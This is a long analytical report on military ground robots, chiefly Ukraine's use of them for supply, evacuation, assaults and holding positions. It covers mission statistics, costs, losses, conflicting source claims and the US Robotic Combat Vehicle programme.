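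High speeds can also mislead when the robot gets help with perception. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size buggy drove itself at 5 m/s, but the researchers had given it a detailed map of the terrain and obstacles in advance. The test showed good vehicle control but did not require the buggy to detect obstacles such as ditches itself.

Price also matters, because an army that expects to lose many robots may prefer a cheap one with a remote driver to an expensive one that drives itself. Rana and colleagues put one full-size research vehicle, with its sensors and driving software, at about $150,000. Their own truck costs about $9,000 but weighs only 11 to 13 kg, so it cannot carry much. Rivero puts a Ukrainian mine-clearing robot at about $20,000.

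### How far ahead air and sea are

Aerial drones spread much earlier than ground robots. Nearly 100 countries had developed or acquired aerial drones by December 2020, according to *Unmanned on the ground* (Alexander, 2020). In June 2021, a Boeing test drone became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel a crewed fighter in flight (Defense Daily, *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*). RACER's buggies made their fast cross-country runs in Texas more than two years later.

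Alexander wrote that both land and sea systems had largely failed to keep pace with aircraft, although the US Navy was already testing Sea Hunter, a 40 m ship that steers itself to track submarines. Open water has far fewer obstacles than a forest, so if obstacles were the whole explanation, uncrewed ships should have been nearly as common as aerial drones in 2020. Cost and demand must have mattered as well.

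Ukraine offers a more direct comparison because its forces use aerial drones and ground robots against the same enemy. A Ukrainian representative told Janes, a defence publisher, in 2026 that aerial drones carried out more than 70% of successful assault missions, while ground robots accounted for "a very small portion" of the lethal attacks. However, attack is the job that suits aerial drones best, so we can learn little from these figures about carrying supplies or watching a road.

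Aerial drones currently lead ground robots mostly in remote control, and are not necessarily far ahead in autonomy. People steer most air and sea drones too, so each extra drone generally needs another operator. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, a company in the industry, that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

Driving remotely over broken ground is hard even for a skilled person, whereas a drone pilot can usually avoid obstacles by flying higher. On one mission, Rivero spent nearly 40 minutes moving his robot down a shallow ravine. None of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres to switch between views. His experience suggests that AI could be useful without matching a good human driver in every respect. Software that steered through the next ten metres of ditch while a person chose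 the route would remove much of the work.

### Did armies simply spend too little on it?

A rival explanation is that ground robots lag because armies bought aircraft instead. Pat Acox, a vice-president at Forterra, which sells autonomous ground vehicles, argues this in *The Autonomy Triad*. He cites a National Defense University study that put US spending in 2021 at $2.8 billion on aerial systems and $241 million on ground vehicles. He also notes that the US Army cancelled its large Future Combat Systems programme, including its robotic vehicles, in 2009. Acox has an interest in more spending on ground vehicles, but later Pentagon figures support his claim about the size of the gap.

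For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for uncrewed surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems, according to Defense Daily. The request for aerial drones was about 45 times the request for ground systems. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the following year's request was much larger, at $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and what the Pentagon calls contested logistics. That total covers all domains, so it does not show whether the share for ground robots grew.

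But armies may have bought fewer ground robots because the robots worked less well, so the difference in spending does not prove that spending caused the lag. Private companies spent many billions of dollars on self-driving cars, and progress was still slow even on paved roads with lane markings and detailed maps, so money alone does not make ground autonomy easy. The companies' work did help produce better sensors and chips, which off-road robots can now use.

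The strongest evidence for the underinvestment argument comes from Ukraine. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, no company in the country made ground robots before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Rivero reports that Ukrainian industry delivered 2,000 of them to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. The army needed the robots and paid for them, and the increase required no breakthrough in autonomy because most of them still had remote drivers. Lack of demand therefore explains much of why armies had so few ground robots before the war.

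It does less to explain why the robots still struggle. The unit commander who described the black soil said about 150 models were in use and many were unsuited to the front. Some of these problems may come from inexperience. A manufacturer told Euromaidan Press, in *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, that aerial drone pilots can practise on simulators but ground robot operators have nothing similar. More money could fix that fairly quickly, and could also buy better tyres, spare vehicles and relay drones, but a robot with its aerial a metre off the ground would still lose its signal behind a bank.

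## Supply and evacuation by ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's army sends ground robots to the front in large numbers despite these problems, because the trip has become too dangerous for people.

Large trucks carry supplies for Ukrainian positions to distribution points in the rear, where soldiers move the load to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally onto their own backs, according to Bidochko. Over about a year, the kill zone grew to several times its earlier depth, according to the Lowy Institute, and units lost so many pickups on supply and evacuation runs that they ran short. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 km to reach or leave their positions.

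Moving 500 kg of supplies on foot can take up to ten soldiers, UNITED24 Media reports, while one ground robot can carry the same load and make several trips in a night. Evacuating one wounded soldier may also endanger a medic and two stretcher-bearers.

The evidence that an army can tolerate losing robots is stronger than the evidence that a robot is more likely than a pickup to get through. Robots are slow, and in cold weather their heat makes them stand out on thermal cameras, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*. But they are small, and they can spread supplies over several routes so that one hit destroys less. A vehicle with nobody aboard can also keep going after damage that would have killed a driver. In November 2025, a robot with an armoured capsule went to fetch a badly wounded soldier who had been waiting for 33 days, after six other robots had failed to reach him. It hit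 a mine, drove another 37 km on a damaged wheel and brought him back alive.

### One supply run

Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows a supply run by Khartiia, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard. The robot, a Tarhan, carried nearly 200 kg.

The run began in a workshop where the 23-year-old commander, call sign "Happy", was planning missions on a laptop. Technicians there fit extra radios to each new robot, and a 21-year-old called "Jess" was soldering a light onto one. Mechanics put the Tarhan on a trailer behind a pickup. After an hour's drive, the pickup collected "Demon", the sergeant responsible for getting food and ammunition to the troops. Soldiers loaded the robot with ammunition, water, energy drinks and cigarettes, then put on body armour for the drive to the launch site.

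There they unloaded the robot quickly, in case a Russian drone found them. Demon called the operator, "Hornet", who was dozens of kilometres away. Hornet steered the robot off the trailer and through the dark at about 8 km/h, over snow and ice. Soldiers at the position came out to collect the supplies, and the robot then had to make the same journey back.

At least seven people took part, or about ten if the mechanics did not also drive the pickup and load the robot. Demon used to deliver the supplies himself.

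Other units divide the work differently. Asia Times describes a run by the 92nd Assault Brigade in which a soldier called Ruslan took the robot forward in a van, with a shotgun for shooting at drones. Vitalik then steered the robot while Serhii navigated, so one robot occupied two operators.

The return trip often goes wrong. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes a new robot crew in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade. Their robot's manual lists a range of 20 km per charge, but deep mud and snow drain the battery much faster. The operator, "Sid", said the robot often makes it only one way before it needs charging, which can take six to eight hours. If it stops on the route, soldiers have to walk several kilometres under the threat of drones to recover it. The 93rd Mechanized Brigade has fitted some of its robots with towing gear to recover others, according to The Insider.

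### What the official count measures

Ukraine's Defence Ministry publishes a monthly count of supply and evacuation missions by ground robots. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) lists the counts up to October.

| Month in 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
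| June | 16,663 |
| July | 19,935 |
| August | 25,136 |
| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026* gives August's total as 25,143. This was the ministry's first figure, which it later revised slightly.

Units log each mission in Delta, the army's battlefield management software, and earn points once staff at Brave1, a state defence technology body, verify the mission. Units can exchange these points for aerial drones, jamming equipment or more ground robots, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026).

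The points give units a reason to record runs they might not have reported before. The government announced points for supply runs only in September 2025, so some of the early growth may come from better reporting. But reporting can't explain most of it. Bidochko notes that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later.

The number of units using robots also rose, from 67 in November 2025 to 117 in January 2026 and 230 in May. Units averaged about 64 missions each in January and 61 in May, or roughly two a day, so almost all the growth in missions between January and May came from new units.

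The count doesn't distinguish missions by length or load, and it combines supply with evacuation, which is much rarer. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026) reports that the National Guard used aerial drones and ground robots to deliver almost 6,200 tonnes and evacuate 499 soldiers, some of them dead. If each load weighed 200 kg, that would be about 62 deliveries for every soldier evacuated.

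The count also doesn't show what share of all supplies the robots carry. Bidochko reports that they make up to 90% of deliveries in one regiment, but units that use robots heavily are not typical. The news outlet RBC-Ukraine puts the share at nearly half of all logistics tasks. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war logistics go robotic in battle zones*, the commander of a robot unit in the 3rd Assault Brigade said that ground robots handled up to 80% of logistics in summer, but that bad weather and a shortage of robots later cut this to about 50%. Heavy aerial drones carry much of the rest.

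### Purchases, prices and losses

By July 2026, the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 ground robots for the year, nearly double the 2025 total. Most were for supply. Many robots take a long time to reach the front. By mid-May, units had ordered over 3,000 through the state's online marketplace and received just over 1,000, according to Euromaidan Press. October's missions averaged fewer than 1.5 per robot contracted by July, so much of the fleet must have been undelivered, destroyed, under repair or doing other work.

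Small Wars Journal puts the price of a ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000. Hornet's estimate of about 1 million hryvnias, or $23,000, falls within that range. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that units have to modify nearly every robot before using it, often adding cameras and a Starlink terminal, so the full cost is higher than the purchase price.

Losses vary widely by place. The Insider reports that near Pokrovsk, one of the most dangerous parts of the front, a supply robot lasted an average of two trips. The head of Tencore, a manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. The national loss rate must be much lower than the one near Pokrovsk. If robots everywhere lasted two trips, Ukraine would have lost more than 15,000 of them in October's missions, about as many as its industry delivered in all of 2025.

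Using robots can make financial sense even at the Pokrovsk loss rate. If a robot lasts two trips, each trip costs about 500,000 hryvnias, half the robot's price. Hornet estimates that losing two soldiers, an armoured vehicle and their equipment costs the state about 50 million. On those figures, the robot is cheaper for the same load whenever a crewed run has more than a 1% chance of ending in such a loss. This calculation values a soldier's life only at the 15 million hryvnias the state pays when he dies, so it understates the case for the robot.

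### Russia's supply robots

Russia uses ground robots for the same work, but on a smaller scale. The Insider describes the tracked Kuryer as one of Russia's most common models. Russian units lost much of their ability to control such robots over long distances in February 2026, when unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine stopped working. Most went back to ordinary radio, and some operators had to stay close to their robots, which exposed them to much of the danger the robots were meant to spare them. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, also blamed military bureaucracy and commanders so afraid of losing expensive equipment that they found it easier to risk a soldier than a robot.

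*More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit 460 Russian ground robots in January, 215 in March and 511 in August. The fall after January is consistent with Russia's loss of Starlink, and the later rise suggests that Russia found other ways to control its robots. But the number of hits also depends on how many drones Ukraine sends to look for the robots.

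Ukraine's figures for Russian ground robot losses conflict. By late November, a Ukrainian ministry had counted over 4,000 hits in 2026, while the General Staff had counted only 3,213 losses since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The two counts probably use different standards. The ministry's includes robots that a drone knocked out but did not destroy, and a robot that Russia repaired could appear in it twice. The General Staff's count was 1,306 destroyed when it first appeared on 3 May, according to *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* (Euromaidan Press). The ministry had recorded 1,191 hits in the first four months of 2026. If both counts were complete and measured the same thing, Russia would have lost only about 115 robots in the previous four years, which is hard to believe.

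Independent counts are far lower. The Insider reports that Oryx and Válka.online, two websites that confirm losses from photographs and videos, had found 71 lost Russian robots and 207 Ukrainian ones by 1 April. A single brigade losing two to five robots a day would pass 207 in less than four months, so these sites miss most losses. Their figures still support the view that Ukraine uses many more robots than Russia, though Ukrainian losses may also be easier to document.

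### How much labour and danger the robots remove

A ground robot can save labour when it replaces soldiers on foot, but probably not when it replaces a pickup. Carrying the Khartiia load on foot would have taken four or five soldiers. The robot run involved at least seven people, but most spent only part of the night on it, and the same team can send out several loads. A pickup with a driver and a guard could have carried much more in one trip, if it could have survived the drive.

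The robots also let older and less experienced soldiers do this work. Sid is 54, had been in the army for six months and learned to operate his robot in a few days. Few men of his age could carry 40 kg to a trench every night. His commander considers ground robots relatively simple to operate, but Small Wars Journal warns that the training is harder than it looks. Euromaidan Press reports a shortage of experienced instructors, and one commander said he had seen operators use the same route for half a year, which makes an ambush easy. Short training may therefore save instructors' time but lead to more lost robots.

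The reduction in danger is much clearer. Suppose, with invented figures, that five soldiers carry 200 kg through the kill zone, walking three hours each way, for a total of 30 person-hours in danger. If a robot carries the load instead, two soldiers might spend ten minutes outside unloading it. If one run in ten also sends two soldiers out for six hours to recover a stuck robot, the average is about 1.5 person-hours in danger per run. Most of that time is spent recovering robots, so better batteries and robots that can tow stuck ones could save more lives than faster unloading.

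This calculation leaves out the launch team and the operators, who are still in some danger. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, cites Ukrainian military sources who reported in early 2026 that Russian forces near Kostyantynivka were targeting drone operators as well as ground robots and supply routes. One evacuation team told CEPA, a think tank in Washington, that it never sends people closer than 5 km to the front if a robot can do the job. But robots can't always make the trip, and the team had to call off one evacuation.

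Evacuation by robot can also endanger the casualty. Bidochko reports that near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 km away. An aerial drone hit the robot on the way and the operator briefly lost contact with it, but the soldier survived. A medic on foot could have treated him during the journey, but commanders considered the route too dangerous for an ordinary vehicle, so without the robot he might have waited longer.

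The best-known estimate of the overall benefit comes from Ukraine's General Staff, which calculated that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%. According to Bidochko, the figure came from a 2024 model, before most units had any robots, so it is a forecast of the maximum reduction. Some reports wrongly present it as a result already achieved. Even a fully robotic supply line would leave the soldiers at the position in danger, because they have to stay there after the robot leaves.

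## Taking and holding positions with ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine also sends armed ground robots against Russian trenches, though far less often than it uses robots to carry supplies. One unit says a single armed robot held Russian troops back for 45 days. RAND and King expect soldiers to keep doing this sort of work for a long time, so these operations are the most direct test of their view.

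The main question in each case is whether the robots destroyed a position, denied it to the enemy, or helped an army seize and hold it.

| Operation | What happened to the ground | What infantry did | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian assault near Bakhmut, spring 2024 | Russia failed to take it | No known part | Forbes |
| Ukrainian assault near Lyptsi, December 2024 | Robots destroyed Russian positions | Advanced in the same sector | Brigade spokesman |
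| Ukrainian assault in Kharkiv Oblast, summer 2025 | Ukraine took a dugout after two Russians surrendered | Took the prisoners and entered the position | The brigade |
| Armed Droid robot, probably autumn 2025 | Ukraine kept it, partly with the robot's fire | Stayed away from the robot's position | The unit's commander |
| Capture announced in April 2026 | Ukraine took a position at an undisclosed place | No part in the assault | President Zelensky |
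| Operation Vivaldi, attacks of September 2026 | Ukraine retook several villages | Rode in and held them | The army corps and outside analysts |
| Assault by 28 robots, November 2026 | Russia kept it | None took part | Russian Telegram channels |

### The first robot assaults

In 2023, a Ukrainian brigade drove a radio-controlled toy car full of explosives into a Russian bunker, according to Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering*. In spring 2024, Russia tried something closer to an infantry attack, sending at least two small tracked robots with grenade launchers at Ukraine's 53rd Mechanized Brigade near the ruins of Bakhmut. The attack failed, according to Charter 97's *Russia Fails First Robotic Ground Assault*, which summarises an article in Forbes.

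Forbes assumed that Russian operators steered the robots by radio, which would have exposed the robots to jamming. RAND analysts had found this weakness in a 2020 war game, in which an American company fought with 11 ground robots alongside its four tanks and 11 infantry fighting vehicles. Russian troops with backpack jammers repeatedly cut the robots off from their operators, so the robots kept stopping as they advanced, and Russian fire knocked them out.

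Ukraine's first large attempt came in December 2024 near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. The attacker was Khartiia, then a brigade, whose supply run Frontliner later followed. Its spokesman said on national television that the brigade had attacked with "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment" and no infantry, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. (An FPV, or first-person-view, drone is a small aircraft that its pilot flies through a camera on board, usually into the target.)

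The newsletter The Counteroffensive later reconstructed the assault in a report that the OSINT Ukraine Archive (2025) reposted. Soldiers spent two days moving about 30 machines to their starting points. Only about half a dozen were ground robots, some with machine guns and others with explosives. Large aerial drones dropped munitions, and one FPV drone carried an assault rifle. Each machine had its own pilot, and the operation used just under 100 soldiers, or about three for every machine.

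Accounts of the result differ. Severini writes that the brigade took Russian positions, while Trench Art says that the robots cleared a trench. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) reports a narrower claim by the spokesman, that the robots destroyed unspecified positions on an unspecified date. The narrower claim fits the plan better, because the planners had defined success as every drone reaching and striking its target rather than as taking ground. Another aim was to prepare an advance by the brigade's own units, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* (2024), and the spokesman said this had worked.

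### Surrendering to a robot

In July 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade announced that robots had taken a Russian dugout in Kharkiv Oblast. A brigade drone operator said its infantry had failed to storm the dugout before. Trench Art describes the attack from the brigade's video. A surveillance drone watched while an FPV drone hit the dugout. A ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines then drove up and exploded. Part of the dugout was still standing, so the brigade sent a second robot. Before it went off, two surviving Russians threw out a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender.

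An aerial drone led the two men down the road to Ukrainian soldiers, who took them prisoner. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry entered the position only after the surrender, once the treeline was clear.

This is better evidence that robots can help take positions than the Lyptsi assault, because Ukrainian forces captured the ground and infantry alone had not managed to. But with the robots, the brigade could only make the Russians choose between surrendering and being blown up. If the two men had stayed silent in an intact cellar, the brigade would have had to keep sending explosives or send a person to look.

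The Lowy Institute reports a later case near Lyman, in January 2026, when three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot. It also reports that Ukraine's defence minister said more than 100 Russians surrendered that winter thanks to uncrewed systems. His figure includes aerial drones, which are far more numerous, so it does not show how many surrendered to ground robots.

### A machine gun for 45 days

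The best-known claim about holding ground concerns the Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. According to *Our terminator* (2025), a report by the Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform, the 3rd Assault Brigade kept one on combat duty for 45 days in a row, and its fire stopped every Russian attempt to break through. Most of the details come from Mykola Zinkevych, who commands NC13, the brigade's company of armed ground robots.

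Aerial drones sent real-time information about Russian movements to an operator some 10 km away, who fired the Droid's machine gun once a threat was confirmed, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Without the drones, the operator would have seen little beyond the bank or hedge nearest the robot.

Every two days, the robot drove back to a crew sheltering about 4 km behind the front line. The crew serviced the gun, restocked the ammunition and charged the battery, Zinkevych said in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*. The work took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought spare battery packs with its own money. The robot therefore spent about 8% of its time being serviced, and later 4%, not counting the drive.

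Zinkevych described a different routine to the manufacturer. The Droid went to a contested crossroads each day and withdrew to a covered location each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. Both accounts could be true if the covered location was near the crossroads and the robot returned to the crew only every second day. In that case, it may have been away from the crossroads for half of the 45 days. It could still have fired on the crossroads from nearby cover, which would count as control in the thin sense, but it did not occupy the crossroads continuously.

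The accounts also disagree about place and date. Washington Technology describes one key intersection, but Business Insider reports that the Droid served at several positions, going wherever a local command post asked for it. Washington Technology dates the mission to the summer of 2025 and Business Insider to December. Summer seems too early because Zinkevych's company was formed only in September 2025, according to Business Insider. December seems too late because reports of the mission were already out on 15 November, according to Khomenko's *Ukraine's Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month*. The mission most likely took place in autumn, since its 45 days would fit between those two dates.

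The unit also says Russian forces never hit or even detected the robot, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Ukraine Says Unmanned Gun Vehicle Held Front for 45 Days*. This is hard to reconcile with the robot firing a heavy machine gun at them regularly for six weeks, though they may have heard the gun without finding it. If the claim is true, the Droid never faced a determined attempt to destroy it, which is how armies usually remove an outpost.

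A rough calculation suggests that the Droid worked somewhere fairly safe for robots. In 45 days it would have gone back for servicing about 22 times. Supply robots near Pokrovsk lasted an average of two trips, which implies roughly a 50% chance of loss on each trip. At that rate, the chance of surviving 22 trips would be about one in four million. With a risk of only 3% per trip, the robot would still have had just a 50% chance of lasting the mission. Russian drones must therefore have found it very rarely, because it was well hidden, the sector was quiet, or both.

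According to Particle.news, the unit says the Droid replaced three to six soldiers at the positions. It probably did not reduce the number of people needed by that many, because an operator and a drone pilot for each of three shifts would make six people, not counting anyone who serviced the robot. However, the same people could look after several robots, and they were kilometres away from the crossroads.

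### The capture announced in April 2026

On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that uncrewed machines alone had captured a Russian position for the first time in the war, and that the Russians there had surrendered. He did not say where the operation took place or how large it was, according to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026). The Ukrainian military analyst Ivan Stupak told the newspaper that the position was probably small and secondary, but that the next one might be larger.

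The capture Zelensky described may not have been recent. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests it could have been a robot assault by Khartiia, footage of which the Wall Street Journal had seen. People went in after that assault to secure the position. The July 2025 surrender would also fit Zelensky's description. RAND called the capture he described a milestone, but without a place, a date or a unit, outsiders cannot check who held the position a week later.

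### Operation Vivaldi

Robots played a part in a much larger success in 2026. Between March and October, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, pushed two Russian armies away from the town of Lyman and back across the Zherebets River. The corps called this counteroffensive Operation Vivaldi.

Other forces had made conditions far better for ground vehicles of any kind, including robots, than in the usual kill zone. Ukrainian warplanes struck targets behind the Russian front for months before the first ground attacks (Axe 2026, *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*). Ukraine also gained the advantage in aerial drones. *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria 2026) reports that armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack, which the Institute for the Study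 of War took as a sign of Ukrainian superiority.

The corps used heavy bomber drones to lift small UGVs over the front and set them down behind it, to attack supply routes and other targets up to 15 km away. NC13 also fitted two grenade launchers to robots that had previously carried only explosives. These robots fired at Russian positions, then drove into the shelters and blew up, while their operators sat up to tens of kilometres from the front, according to РБК-Україна's *Роботи з гранатометами пішли на штурм* (2026). The corps thought the Russians might have mistaken the robots for a full assault group.

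Against the strongest positions, the corps packed old Soviet armoured personnel carriers with explosives and sent them in with nobody aboard. The 3rd Assault Brigade used two of these at the villages of Nove and Katerynivka, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian troops turn old APCs into unmanned bombs to breach Russian defenses* (2026). General Andrii Biletskyi, the corps commander, reported that Ukrainian forces recovered 51 km² and captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in the third phase of the operation (Revishvili, *Must-read*, 2026). He also credited deception, which had drawn Russian reserves to the wrong place.

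In Vivaldi, robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in on armoured vehicles and hold the ground, according to *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026). Of all these operations, Vivaldi is the clearest case of Ukraine seizing and keeping a substantial area, and it is also the one where infantry had the largest role. The robots took over some of the most dangerous work of the assault, which was approaching bunkers that still had defenders in them.

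### Twenty-eight robots without infantry

In early November 2026, reports emerged that the same corps had attacked near the Zherebets with 28 ground robots and no infantry. Eighteen each carried two AT4 anti-tank launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight were mobile bombs, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). Russian forces said they stopped the robots with FPV drones and bombs dropped from the air. Axe (2026) agrees in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the Russian drones won.

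The numbers come from Russian Telegram channels, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. If they are right, this force could not have held a trench for long even if it had reached one. An AT4 fires a single shot, so the 18 robots armed with them had 36 shots in total and nobody to reload. The eight mobile bombs would have destroyed themselves. Only the two grenade-launcher robots could have kept firing, until they ran out of ammunition. Unless Ukraine had more robots or soldiers ready to follow, the attack could at best have emptied the position.

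Ukraine's losses in the defeat were small by military standards. No Ukrainian soldier died in the attack, and at the usual price of a ground robot, losing all 28 would cost less than a million dollars, plus the weapons. Axe expects Ukraine to try again, since it is building these machines by the tens of thousands. Whether it does better next time will probably depend on aerial drones, since even crewed vehicles got through in September, when Russian drones were largely out of the fight.

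### What a robot outpost cannot do

If a group of robots like the Droid reached the village and drove the defenders out of the street, much of an infantry platoon's work would still be left to do.

The robots could not clear the cellars. A robot can drive into a shelter and explode, and in January 2026 the 3rd Assault Brigade sent one carrying 12 anti-tank mines against Russians hiding in a building. The explosion kills whoever is inside, including anyone about to surrender and any villagers sheltering with them, and wrecks a building the attacker might want to use. To clear a cellar without destroying it, a person or machine has to go inside and search it. The Lowy Institute lists clearing trenches and urban buildings among the jobs for which Ukraine still needs soldiers.

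The robots also could not dig. DW reports that infantry on both sides now live in tunnels because anything on the surface attracts drones. Robots need cover too, but the existing trenches suit people better than robots. The head of one Ukrainian foundation told the Lowy Institute that trenches will have to be wider, smoother and better protected from above so that ground robots can move through them. An excavator could do this extra digging faster than soldiers with shovels, but it would be an easy target near the front.

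A soldier can clear a jammed gun or change a battery at the position, while the Droid had to drive 4 km to a crew. Zinkevych refuses to risk a person's life to retrieve a broken robot and sends another robot to tow it when possible, so a breakdown leaves the position empty until a replacement arrives. An army could shorten the time a position is empty by rotating two or three robots through it, which would not necessarily require many more people.

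Taking prisoners is also difficult without soldiers. An aerial drone can lead a willing prisoner down a road, as one did in July 2025, but it cannot search him for a grenade, bandage his leg or stop him from running into the woods except by attacking him. In the July 2025 case, Ukrainian soldiers waiting down the road handled these tasks.

Ukraine also chooses to limit its armed robots. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting robots decide whom to kill, because children and elderly people still live near the fighting. A person must therefore approve every armed robot's shots, and a robot that loses its link to that person becomes much less useful. This constraint is mostly moral and political, so better software could loosen it sooner than the others, and an army with fewer scruples might not accept it.

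### How reliable the reports are

Nearly all reports of success come from the units that carried out the operations or from the company that made the robot, and both benefit from good news. DevDroid sells the Droid, and Zinkevych's company pays for some of its development through crowdfunding. Newspapers then repeat these reports, so ten articles about one operation may rest on a single video or interview.

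These reports use their terms loosely, and several events have been called a "first". Khartiia announced its first attack with robots instead of infantry in December 2024. The 3rd Assault Brigade called its July 2025 operation the first confirmed and successful assault with only uncrewed platforms, according to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian brigade conducts assault operation, takes Russian troops prisoner*. Zelensky announced another first in April 2026, and 24 Канал in November called the 28-robot attack the first in history. The Lowy Institute describes the January 2026 surrender as probably the first to a ground robot, but the 3rd Assault Brigade had claimed that first six months earlier. Narrow definitions of "assault" or "surrender" can reconcile some of these claims, but the definitions change from one announcement to the next.

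Sources conflict even on basic figures, such as how much ground Operation Vivaldi regained. Axe puts it at about 34 square miles, or 88 km², while 24 Канал gives more than 176 km², twice as much.

Failures are harder to find. The defending side or the press reported the two in the table, and no Ukrainian unit seems to have disclosed a comparable defeat of its own. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First Ever Assault Done Exclusively With Drones* does acknowledge setbacks in the Lyptsi assault. We don't know whether Ukraine attempted four such assaults or forty, so we cannot calculate a success rate from three published successes.

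A robot assault can also succeed when most of its robots fail. One officer reported that in some conditions only one robot in five arrives. Even at that rate, the probability that at least one of six robots gets through is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, if their chances are independent. In practice they are not, because a jammer or a good drone team that stops one robot will often stop the rest. A single arrival may be enough to blow up a dugout, but keeping a gun at a crossroads requires robots to arrive again and again.

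Still, some of the evidence comes from Russian sources, which have no reason to make Ukraine look good. Russian forces filmed a bomber drone carrying a ground robot in July 2026, and Russian channels described the November assault as a worrying development. It is well established that Ukraine attacks with armed ground robots, sometimes without infantry alongside, but it is unclear how often these attacks succeed.

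### How much holding the robots have done

Holding a position in Ukraine no longer requires many soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 km of front, or about one person for every 400 to 800 metres. They rely on drones, sensors, minefields and artillery to stop most attackers. If those fighters count as holding the front, it would be unfair to say the Droid didn't hold its position because it depended on aerial drones and spent some nights elsewhere.

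By this modest standard, the Droid's mission is reasonable evidence that a robot can take an infantry team's place at a position for weeks, as long as drones watch over it, people nearby service it and the enemy rarely finds it. The evidence would be much stronger if it came from someone other than the unit and the manufacturer.

There is no good evidence yet that robots can hold a position against an enemy who knows where they are and keeps attacking. No sufficiently detailed account describes robots capturing a position and then keeping it by themselves. Infantry moved in after the surrender in 2025 and during Vivaldi. A more convincing test would be a robot garrison that loses machines to enemy fire, receives replacements and still holds the position a month later, with Russian reports or satellite images to confirm it.

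## Ground robot programmes and trials outside Ukraine

Ukraine's army took up ground robots during a war, when it was short of soldiers and expected to lose many of the machines. The American, Russian, Israeli and British armies began under less pressure, and most began years earlier.

### The US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) was meant to scout ahead of the US Army's crewed fighting vehicles and guard their flanks. The Army's 2019 plan called for three sizes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The light version would weigh up to 10 tons and carry weapons such as anti-tank missiles, and the Army would accept losing it in combat. The heavy version would weigh 20 to 30 tons, and it had to be able to defeat any known enemy armoured vehicle and survive as well as a crewed vehicle.

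Even a successful RCV would have needed soldiers nearby, because operators were to control the robots from inside crewed vehicles. The Army only hoped that better AI would eventually let one operator control several robots.

The Army scaled back its plan as trials went on. In 2020, it announced orders for four light and four medium prototypes, and soldiers tested light prototypes in the Californian desert in the summer of 2023. That August, the Army postponed the medium version, and by the following March it had settled on a single vehicle. Four teams then competed to build it. The Army planned to choose a team in March 2025 and equip its first unit in fiscal year 2028.

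The driving software was well behind this schedule. After an off-road assessment in June 2024, one official said industry was "nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy." Another said soldiers often had to step in. The Army was also developing its own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel, which the Senate Armed Services Committee urged it to reconsider. Manufacturers complained that the Army was buying the vehicle, its weapons and its radios separately without explaining how they would fit together.

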